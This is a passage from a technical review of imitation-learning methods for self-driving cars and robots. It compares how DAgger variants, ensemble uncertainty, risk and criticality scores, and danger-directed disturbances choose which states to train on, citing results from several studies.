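UAIL gave the highest success rates and the fewest infractions during collection, though it was level with DART in the training town. DAgger may have scored low because people find it awkward to drive a car that keeps taking control away at random. Each method had only one round, so the experiment can't show whether a policy forgets in later rounds.

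In the second row, adding only the most uncertain old recordings gave better results than training on all of them, which reached 55% in the training town and 40% in the new one. This suggests that much of the benefit came from choosing recordings well rather than collecting more. Cui and colleagues suspect that the full set mixed different driving styles. In the training town, the car completed more routes with uncertain recordings than with random ones, but it drove 0.90 kilometres per infraction with both.

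The 2024 mean-field method changes Prakash and colleagues' procedure so that the expert takes over when uncertainty is more than one standard deviation above its average. It keeps the fixed buffer. Performance is measured by CARLA's driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. The penalty for running a red light is 0.7, so running two reduces the score to 49% of what it would otherwise be. The method scored 27.9, 32% higher than Prakash and colleagues' method.

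This seems to contradict Prakash and colleagues' comparison, in which uncertainty had failed. However, they used uncertainty only to choose from trips the learner had driven alone. In the 2024 method the expert also takes over, which keeps the car away from places where the labels are useless. In one example from that paper, the learner drove onto the pavement, and in such cases the expert often couldn't find its way back either. Because the handover and the choice of states changed together, the improvement may come partly from the handover.

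The uncertainty-based version also did worse at traffic lights than Prakash and colleagues' method. The paper attributes this to the network's poor perception of small objects, which made its uncertainty estimates unreliable there. Adding states chosen by simple rules made up for this weakness. The rules select states where the car is at a junction or turning, where pedestrians are on the road, or where the car would hit the vehicle ahead within 2.4 seconds at current speeds.

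In one version of Filos and colleagues' method, CARLA's autopilot supplies a path when the ensemble's disagreement about its chosen path passes a threshold. The car follows the autopilot's path, and the models train on it. On four of the hardest tasks, success rose as the number of these demonstrations increased from zero to three.

But Filos and colleagues update the models only on the new demonstrations, as Kamrani and colleagues did with the car that forgot. They acknowledge that their method is prone to catastrophic forgetting, leave the problem to future work, and report the effect of the demonstrations only on the new tasks. The ensemble may request demonstrations in the right situations, but a car that learns to handle roundabouts this way could lose its ability to handle ordinary junctions.

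### A real car in a car park

*Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (Ahn, Kim and Park, 2022) applied a DAgger variant to a real car, which drove through car parks at up to 2.2 metres per second among stationary obstacles. The expert watched the camera image and clicked on the point the car should head for. A person can do this while the network is steering, without the controls feeling delayed as they do in plain DAgger.

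The expert took control when its point was too far from the network's or when the network was too uncertain. The paper's pseudocode requires both conditions, but its text suggests that either is enough. The uncertainty was a variance that the network learned to output alongside its action, not the spread of an ensemble. Only the states in which the expert took over went into the dataset.

Ahn and colleagues set the error threshold as high as they could without letting the car hit anything. They reasoned that people who decide for themselves when to intervene do so early, so near-collisions are rarely recorded. The high threshold directly addresses this problem, but it still leaves out the states closest to an accident.

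Their figures show that the learner received fewer corrections as it improved. Over five rounds, the number of new examples fell from 3,258 to 2,263, 2,088, 1,505 and finally 731, while the learner's share of control rose from 44% to 90%. Corrections still made up about 60% of the dataset after the fifth round, because the learner's routine driving was never added to it.

Ahn and colleagues also gave larger mistakes more weight in training. They multiplied the network's error in each state by

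```
1 + 1.5 · e
```

where e is the distance between the learner's point and the expert's when the car recorded the state. With e = 0.2, the factor is 1.3. After the first round, the weighted policy's total error on the recorded states was 38% lower than that of an unweighted one. After the fifth round it was only 9% lower. The weighting thus seems to speed up learning more than it changes where learning ends. The comparison measures agreement with the expert, though, not safety.

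### Weighting recorded driving

Companies with fleets of cars have far more recorded driving than any expert could correct, so several researchers have tried training more often on selected parts of the recordings. These experiments test whether extra training on selected states prevents crashes. They can't test whether a skill fades over DAgger rounds, because the set of recordings is fixed and there are no such rounds.

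In *Mining the Long Tail*, Guillen-Perez (2025) compared six weighting schemes on more than 100,000 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company. The learner used conservative Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that trains on recordings and keeps its value estimates low for actions they don't support. Early in training, the learner also imitated the human driver.

Guillen-Perez used an ensemble of five cloned policies, each trained on a different 80% of the data, and scored each moment by the variance of their proposed accelerations plus the variance of their proposed turning rates. Every scene was missing from one policy's training data, so the score partly measures how well a policy handles a scene it hasn't seen. Guillen-Perez computed the scores once, before the main training, and drew high-scoring moments more often. The paper describes no importance weights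 to offset the extra draws, so they probably had their full effect on training.

The table gives the percentage of 1,000 held-out scenes in which each kind of failure occurred.

| How training chose moments | Collision | Left the road | Ran a red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 14.0 | 24.0 | 13.5 |
| By a hand-written danger score | 8.0 | 20.5 | 3.5 |
| By how rare the driver's action was | 6.5 | 16.5 | 4.0 |
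| By ensemble disagreement | 5.5 | 15.0 | 2.5 |

The paper's main comparison is with a uniform learner that had a 16.0% collision rate. Unlike the weighted learners, it never imitated the human driver, so 14.0% is a fairer baseline. Weighting by disagreement still cut collisions by about 60% from that baseline, far more than chance would explain with 1,000 scenes.

Disagreement's lead over action rarity is only one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Action rarity needs no ensemble. It counts how often drivers brake, accelerate and turn by various amounts, then samples unusual combinations, such as emergency braking, more often. It would miss a danger that a good driver handled by easing off gently in advance, but disagreement might miss it too.

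Guillen-Perez also tried giving each whole scene a single weight, based mostly on its most extreme moments. The collision rate was higher with all three kinds of score, for example 8.5% instead of 5.5% with ensemble disagreement. Whole scenes include the approach to the danger as well as the emergency, but they also include many routine moments, which likely made the results worse by diluting the important ones again.

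This is the clearest evidence that sampling by ensemble disagreement can make a driving policy safer, but it comes from reinforcement learning. The learner's reward included a penalty for getting close to other road users, so practising uncertain moments also taught it which of them were dangerous. A DAgger learner receives no such penalty and learns only from the expert's actions.

Waymo researchers scored recordings by danger in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022). Their training data came from simulations in which other driving programs replayed recorded situations. They trained a network to predict from a ten-second recording whether such a program would cause a collision or near miss, using 5,600 recordings with a bad outcome and 80,000 without. The network could score millions of new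 recordings without simulating each one.

Most recorded driving is of little use for learning about danger. In a random sample, about half the recordings had no other moving road users, and in another quarter the other road users may have been too far away to matter. An imitation learner trained on a random tenth of the data did as well as one trained on all of it. When Bronstein and colleagues instead chose a tenth that favoured difficult recordings, the learner had 15% fewer collisions than one trained on all the data.

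Unlike ensemble disagreement, their score can flag a situation in which the learner is confident and wrong, as long as other programs have failed in similar ones. But the score depends on earlier failures, which a company developing self-driving cars has and most researchers don't.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of score to test how much training should emphasize difficult recordings. They trained on all recordings, the most difficult 10% or the most difficult 1%. The table gives the percentage of test scenes in which the car collided or left the road. Adversarial imitation lets the learner drive in simulation and rewards it when a second network can't distinguish its trips from the expert's.

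| Training data | Cloning, hardest 1% of scenes | Cloning, all scenes | Adversarial, hardest 1% of scenes | Adversarial, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 9.7 | 4.4 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| Hardest 10% | 5.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardest 1% | 7.7 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Training on the hardest 10% of recordings reduced failures in difficult scenes by about 40% and did no harm in ordinary ones. Training on only the hardest 1% made cloning worse everywhere, even in the hardest scenes. Lu and colleagues explain that imitation needs a lot of data to learn how people prefer to drive. The hardest 1% contained 40,000 recordings and the hardest 10% contained 400,000, so the damage may come from too little data rather than too few easy scenes. Resampling with a minimum share of uniform draws would avoid both problems, because it discards nothing.

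Lu and colleagues then combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using a reward that fell when the car came within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. Trained on the hardest 10% of scenes, this learner failed in 2.6% of the hardest scenes, compared with 4.2% for adversarial imitation. The reward adds information about how bad an error is, which an expert's label lacks. But the learner also covered only 88% of the human driver's distance, compared with 97% for adversarial imitation, so some of the gain may come from driving more slowly or stopping short.

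## When does uncertainty miss danger, and what finds it better?

Ensemble disagreement depends on what the networks have learned about a state, while danger depends on what happens after a wrong action. Either can therefore be high when the other is low.

| | A wrong action does little harm | A wrong action leads to a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Networks disagree | Hot-air balloon over an empty country road | Child running out between parked cars, where only some networks brake |
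| Networks agree | Open road by day | Busy shopping street that the networks know well, or a pedestrian whom they all miss |

The bottom right cell contains two different cases that look the same without the expert's label. The networks agree on the right action on the shopping street but on a wrong one for the missed pedestrian, as the five networks that barely braked did.

Confident mistakes are the more harmful error for a method that relies on disagreement, because the learner can keep repeating them without ever being corrected. This probably happened with DADAgger.

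Sampling by uncertainty can also waste labels and training time on states that are unfamiliar but harmless, such as a balloon by the road. This partly corrects itself, because the networks' predictions agree after training on a few such examples. But camera images contain many kinds of harmless novelty, which may be one reason dropout uncertainty did so poorly in Prakash and colleagues' comparison.

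### Unusual actions and unusual surroundings

The dangers that uncertainty detects also depend on what the network predicts. *Towards Defensive Autonomous Driving* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a real car and introduced the R3 Driving Dataset. The dataset contains 42,400 moments of normal driving on highways, city streets and a test track, and 369 short episodes of bad driving staged on the test track, such as weaving, drifting out of lane and nearly hitting another car.

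They compared two warning signals. The first comes from a mixture density network, which predicts the driver's action as a weighted mixture of several bell curves. Its epistemic uncertainty is the spread of the curves' means:

```
epistemic = Σ weight_j · (mean_j − overall mean)²
```

This resembles ensemble variance, but the curves all come from one network. The other signal comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses the state into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. The state includes the positions and speeds of up to five nearby vehicles. If the rebuilt state differs a lot from the original, the state is probably unlike the training data.

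The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen moment of bad driving gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. For a useless signal, this probability would be 0.5.

| Kind of bad driving | Epistemic, one moment | Epistemic, five moments | Rebuilding error, one moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving, straight road | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Drifting out of lane, straight road | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
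| Near collision, straight road | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Dangerous overtaking, straight road | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Near collision, crossroads | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Epistemic uncertainty was better at detecting weaving and drifting, while rebuilding error was better at detecting near collisions and dangerous overtaking. Oh and colleagues explain that epistemic uncertainty reflects variation in the car's own action, whereas rebuilding error rises when the surroundings are unusual. If another car cuts in, the positions of nearby vehicles are unusual, but every curve in the mixture may still predict carrying on as normal, which keeps epistemic uncertainty low. A weaving car on an empty road has ordinary surroundings, so the autoencoder rebuilds them with little error.

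The gap between the mixture network and the autoencoder was smaller when the mixture network received five consecutive moments, including the car's four previous actions. At crossroads, its score for near collisions rose from 0.61 to 0.79, close to the autoencoder's 0.84. So some of its weakness came from receiving only a single moment.

An ensemble might give different results from a mixture network. Staging the bad driving may also have made it easier to detect, because all of it took place on the test track, compared with 43% of the normal driving. Reconstruction error still measures unfamiliarity, so it would miss familiar dangers and could flag harmless but unusual situations.

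### Estimating the risk of failure

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, combine ensemble disagreement with an estimate of how likely the learner is to fail. Their concern is bottlenecks like those Menda and colleagues described, for example moving a fork close to someone's mouth. Their program calls the expert if either score is high:

```
call the expert if  novelty(s) > δ  or  risk(s) > β

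novelty(s) = variance of the ensemble's actions
risk(s)    = 1 − Q(s, learner's action)
```

Q estimates the chance that the learner will reach the goal, and a separate network learns it from past attempts. Its training target is 1 in a goal state and γ times the value of the next state everywhere else, where γ is slightly below 1. Risk therefore also rises with distance from the goal. With γ = 0.99, a state 50 steps from the goal has a risk of about 0.4 even if the learner is certain to get there.

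The user chooses how often the program should call for help, for example in 1% of steps. The program then sets the thresholds δ and β so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed each one. This avoids tuning by hand, but roughly the same share of states counts as risky whether the task is dangerous or harmless.

In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. The table gives the number of successes in 100 trials without help and in 20 trials with a person available, along with the average number of human actions per successful training episode.

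| Reason for calling the expert | Success alone | Success with help | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty only | 49 | 18 | 7.8 |
| Risk only | 49 | 12 | 35.1 |
| Novelty or risk | 73 | 20 | 43.6 |

The combined rule worked best, though it also used the most human actions. Those extra actions could explain part of its advantage over novelty alone, but much less of its advantage over risk alone. When help was available, novelty alone did better than risk alone. Hoque and colleagues point out that the risk estimate is reliable only near states it was trained on, so their rule calls the expert in unfamiliar states whatever the estimated risk.

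The method also needs a test for success. For a car, finishing the trip without a collision would be closer to what matters here than reaching the destination. Reaching the destination would be a poor test because getting stuck behind a parked van would count as a failure, just like hitting a pedestrian.

### Where a small error matters

A high risk of failure doesn't show whether a better action would help. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, instead measure how much harm a small error could do. They call this a state's criticality:

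```
C(s) = max over |δ| ≤ ε of  [ Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a* + δ) ]
```

Here a* is the expert's action, δ is an error no larger than ε, and Q is the expected success if the learner continues afterwards. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the car needs 10 metres to stop under full braking. If a pedestrian is exactly 10 metres ahead, a brake pressure of 0.8 instead of 1 causes a collision, so criticality is high. If the pedestrian is 6 metres ahead, criticality is close to zero because a collision is already unavoidable. Criticality is also close to zero on an open road, where the car can correct a small error later.

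Ciftci and colleagues estimate criticality by freezing a cloned policy and training a second network to make the task fail by slightly disturbing the policy's actions. Another network, the critic, learns from these attempts to predict how likely failure is after each action. They then score each recorded state by how much adding the disturbance to the expert's action raises the predicted likelihood of failure. Because the critic's predictions account for further disturbances, scores can rise before the last chance to act.

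They also prove a bound that supports using criticality as a training weight:

```
expert's result − learner's result
    ≤  E[ C(s) · (size of learner's error in s)² ] / ((1 − γ) · ε²)  +  small terms
```

The average E is over states the expert visits. DAgger's bound weights every mistake by the worst-case harm u, whereas this bound weights each error by the harm it could do in that state. The proof assumes that success changes smoothly with the action, which is doubtful at exactly 10 metres, where slightly weaker braking turns a safe stop into a collision. Ciftci and colleagues present the bound as motivation for their design, not as a guarantee for the trained estimator.

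The table shows success rates in 100 simulated trials after weighted behaviour cloning. All the weighting rules concentrated training to the same degree but favoured different states.

| States favoured in training | Stacking cubes | Turning a tap | Inserting a peg | Hammering a nail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 39 | 26 | 61 |
| Close to the object | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Large variation in value across all actions | 77 | 45 | 10 | 65 |
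| High criticality | 91 | 47 | 25 | 83 |

Criticality gave clear gains in stacking and hammering. It didn't help in the peg task, where the cloned policy was already fairly accurate in critical states. Considering all possible actions worked less well, perhaps because it includes errors the learner would hardly ever make. On a motorway, for example, a full turn of the wheel would be disastrous almost anywhere, so including it doesn't help identify the places where a small steering error matters.

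Favouring states close to the object ruined the policy. A score based on distance to the nearest pedestrian might seem just as sensible for a car, so engineers should test a danger score before relying on it.

On a real robot arm, criticality weighting raised success from 56% to 76% in stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% in hanging up a roll of tape, with 25 trials per policy. Training the network that produces the disturbances took 50 attempts for stacking and 150 for hanging tape. For a car, this training would have to happen in a simulator because it deliberately causes failures.

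The critic also needs enough training. In three of the four simulated tasks, when the critic and the disturbing network were only half trained, disturbing the steps they rated as critical did no more damage than disturbing random steps. The study didn't compare criticality with ensemble disagreement, and it used a fixed set of demonstrations, so it doesn't show how reliable the scores would be over DAgger rounds.

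### Watching for lost progress

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a signal that doesn't depend on the learner's networks. A separate model, trained on many robot tasks, uses the camera images and the instruction to estimate how much of the task the robot has completed, from 0 to 1. Progress falls when the robot drops a cup and doesn't rise when it keeps missing the cup.

The program calls a person in either of two cases:

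- Over the last 75 steps, progress has fallen almost steadily and is at least 0.05 below its highest value in that window.
- Over the last 225 steps, progress has shown no upward trend.

"Almost steadily" means the rank correlation between progress and time is below −0.9, where −1 would mean a fall at every step. The progress model stays fixed, so the thresholds don't need recalibrating after each round of training.

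On four simulated tasks, the best settings told failed attempts from successful ones with a balanced accuracy of at least 96%, higher than any of the five rival methods. Li and colleagues then used one group of settings for four tasks on a real robot, with 20 trials per policy. The table gives success rates in per cent after two rounds of corrections.

| Method | Stack blocks | Pick up a marker | Move bread | Empty a basket |
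|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 65 | 20 | 35 | 75 |
| Reward-DAgger | 80 | 40 | 45 | 90 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 55 | 25 | 50 | 80 |
| Diff-DAgger | 70 | 40 | 30 | 80 |

Reward-DAgger had the best or joint best result on three of the four tasks, though many of the differences were only one or two trials. ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger often triggered human intervention during attempts that were going well, so some corrections covered unfamiliar but harmless states.

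The progress signal avoids some of that waste, but it reacts only after something has gone wrong. For a car making five decisions a second, 75 steps last 15 seconds, but at 10 metres per second, a car that doesn't brake hits a pedestrian 16 metres away in 1.6 seconds. Its progress along the route keeps rising until the collision. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less suitable where failures are dangerous or hard to recover from. The method could still find crashes in recordings of simulated trips, and the engineer would then restart the car from a few seconds before each crash.

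### Creating dangerous states

All these signals need dangerous states to occur before they can detect them. Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-GIL*, create such states by disturbing the expert's driving:

```
executed action = expert's action + disturbance
stored example  = (state, expert's action)
```

In the braking example, the disturbance would cancel part of the expert's braking. The car would then be going faster at 12 metres than the expert intended, and the expert would still label that state "brake hard". This adds examples of the late stages of danger, which are missing when the expert takes over early. Near misses would also keep occurring as the learner improves, because they no longer depend on the learner driving badly.

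To choose the disturbance, the program computes a safety value for every state. This value is the smallest margin from failure the system will reach under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. A negative value means failure is unavoidable. At each step, the disturbance pushes the system towards lower safety values, with a random limit on its strength.

In a test with a small quadrotor, a person flew five demonstrations on courses with two or four cylinders. The cloned policy then crashed in 11 of 20 flights, while the policy trained with disturbances that push towards danger never crashed. Half of the flights were on courses that neither policy had trained on. In a simulated test with a wheeled robot, random disturbances didn't reduce collisions, so pushing towards danger seems to matter. Adding the danger-directed disturbances to the expert's driving in DAgger also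 made the learner much safer than DAgger alone.

The method needs a model of how the system moves, a definition of failure and an expert who can recover from the disturbances. For the wheeled robot, which has only three state variables, Ciftci and colleagues computed the safety value on a grid of about a million points. Grids grow quickly as state variables are added, and one for city traffic would be far too large. They used a neural network for the quadrotor and suggest such networks for larger systems. A model of a car's brakes doesn't predict when a child will run into the road, so the simulator would need to control the child as well.

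*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* creates variations around recorded corrections instead of disturbing the expert during a drive. After each round, the program compares the learner's proposed movements with the expert's recorded ones to find the typical direction of the learner's errors. It runs a blend of the two in a simulator to estimate how far the learner drifts from the expert's path. It then shifts the recorded states randomly, based on that direction and distance, and computes movements that lead back to the path.

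In a simulated task where a two-dimensional robot arm reaches through narrow gaps, the extra examples raised success by an average of 2.8 percentage points over HG-DAgger when both used the same human-style corrections from a planning program. They did about as well as the best fixed noise level, without the need to search for it. In a more realistic simulation with camera images, success after one round was 68.8% with the extra examples, compared with 57.4%, but the gap shrank to about 5 points after two rounds, which could be due to chance.

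This method needs a diffusion policy, a simulator and a simple way to compute the path back. The path is easier to compute for an arm that moves to specified joint angles than for a car in traffic. The noise matches the learner's average error, so a rare but large error has little influence on it. The method is therefore better suited to everyday drift than to rare failures, such as missing a pedestrian once in a thousand trips.

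### The cost of too much danger

Training on more dangerous states can make ordinary behaviour worse. With the wheeled robot in *SAFE-GIL*, raising the largest disturbance from 20% to 60% of the steering range cut collisions from 19% to 7% of trials but increased the average cost of safe trips by 6%. With a simulated aircraft that steered along a runway by camera, raising the largest disturbance from 10% to 50% reduced how often the aircraft left the runway from 66% to 11% of trials but increased its mean squared distance from the centre line by 48%.

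At the intermediate setting of 30%, the aircraft still left the runway in 63% of trials, which was almost no improvement, although about two-thirds of the increase in distance had already occurred. Ciftci and colleagues attribute the increase in distance to having fewer examples of ordinary operation. Part of it may also come from averaging only over safe trips, because a safer policy's average includes difficult trips that another policy would have failed.

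The best amount of noise can also change during training. In the flat-arm task from *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, the largest fixed noise level had a higher success rate than ordinary HG-DAgger after one round (83.2% against 79.9%) but a lower one after five (84.8% against 87.3%). This suggests reducing the noise as the learner improves. But the overall success rate mostly reflects common situations, and reducing the noise too far could bring back the shortage of dangerous examples.

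Repeating a few examples too often can lead to overfitting. A useful measure of concentration is the effective sample size, given here as a share of the dataset:

```
effective share = 1 / (N · Σ P(i)²)
```

N is the number of stored states and P(i) is the chance of drawing state i. Uniform sampling gives 100%. In the earlier example with 400 dangerous states among 100,000, drawing each dangerous state 28 times as often gives about 30%. Drawing each one 2,000 times as often, as pure sampling by disagreement did with α = 1, gives 0.5%, so training relies mostly on about 500 examples.

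In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci and colleagues varied this share in two tasks. In cube stacking, the success rate was 84% to 91% for effective shares from 9% to 72%, compared with 68% for uniform training. In tap turning, shares as low as 10% also did no harm. Strong emphasis can therefore be safe if the score is good and the dataset is large, but 0.5% is far below the range tested.

Extra practice can also go to situations that rarely arise in use. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a clothes-folding robot system that came first of 62 teams in a simulated competition and second in the real-world final. Before the final, Larchenko recorded 471 attempts in which a person corrected the real robot, focusing on the hardest starting positions. The final's starting positions were mostly easier than expected, and Larchenko judged the work on recovery "partly wasted". Practising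 clean folds from easy positions might have earned more points.

In the simulated round, Larchenko also favoured difficult cases, drawing demonstrations of each garment in proportion to

```
e^(3 · (1 − success rate))
```

A garment that the robot folded 20% of the time therefore appeared about eight times as often as one it folded 90% of the time. That emphasis suited this test better, because every garment counted equally towards the final score. Larchenko ran few controlled comparisons and did not measure the effect of either choice.

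The shirt-folding competition is an imperfect guide to driving, where some failures do far more harm than others. In the competition, a badly folded shirt counts the same whether its starting position was common or rare, so practice should use the same mix of starting positions as the test.

### Combining uncertainty and risk

The best way to combine the scores depends on the decision being made. For calling the expert, ThriftyDAgger's "either one" rule makes sense because a missed danger is worse than an unnecessary call. The rule also lets uncertainty trigger a call in unfamiliar states, where the risk estimate is unreliable, and lets risk trigger one in familiar states, where it is more useful.

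For resampling, the bound in *Where Small Mistakes Matter* suggests multiplying criticality by the learner's squared error. DAgger's stored states all have labels, so the program can compute that error directly. For states the expert hasn't yet labelled, ensemble variance has to replace the error. The table compares three products, using variances and errors from earlier examples and assumed values for criticality.

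| Situation | Variance v | Criticality C | v · C | (v + 0.02) · C | Squared error · C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0.00004 | 0.01 | 0.0000004 | 0.0002 | 0.0000004 |
| Balloon, networks disagree | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| Pedestrian, networks disagree | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Pedestrian, all wrong together | 0.00004 | 0.9 | 0.00004 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The plain product v · C ranks the pedestrian whom all the networks miss below the balloon. Adding a small constant to the variance fixes this, because a critical state then keeps a fairly high score even when the networks agree. But the constant also gives extra weight to critical states that the learner already handles well, including many on the shopping street. Once labels are available, the error-based score avoids this and ranks the missed pedestrian highest.

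Multiplying the error-based score by criticality doesn't fix its weakness at amber lights, where an inconsistent instructor keeps the error high. In that case, the engineer could use variance with a constant, or first decide which of the instructor's responses the car should learn.

No published work seems to have tested these products in DAgger. They also rely on a critic that recognises danger. If the critic has never learned that dark shapes at the roadside can be pedestrians, it may give them a low criticality for the same reason that the networks fail to brake. Training the critic on simulated crashes, rather than only on the learner's own trips, would make it less likely to share the networks' mistake. Having the expert also label some randomly chosen states, as Luijkx and colleagues did, can reveal mistakes that neither score detects.
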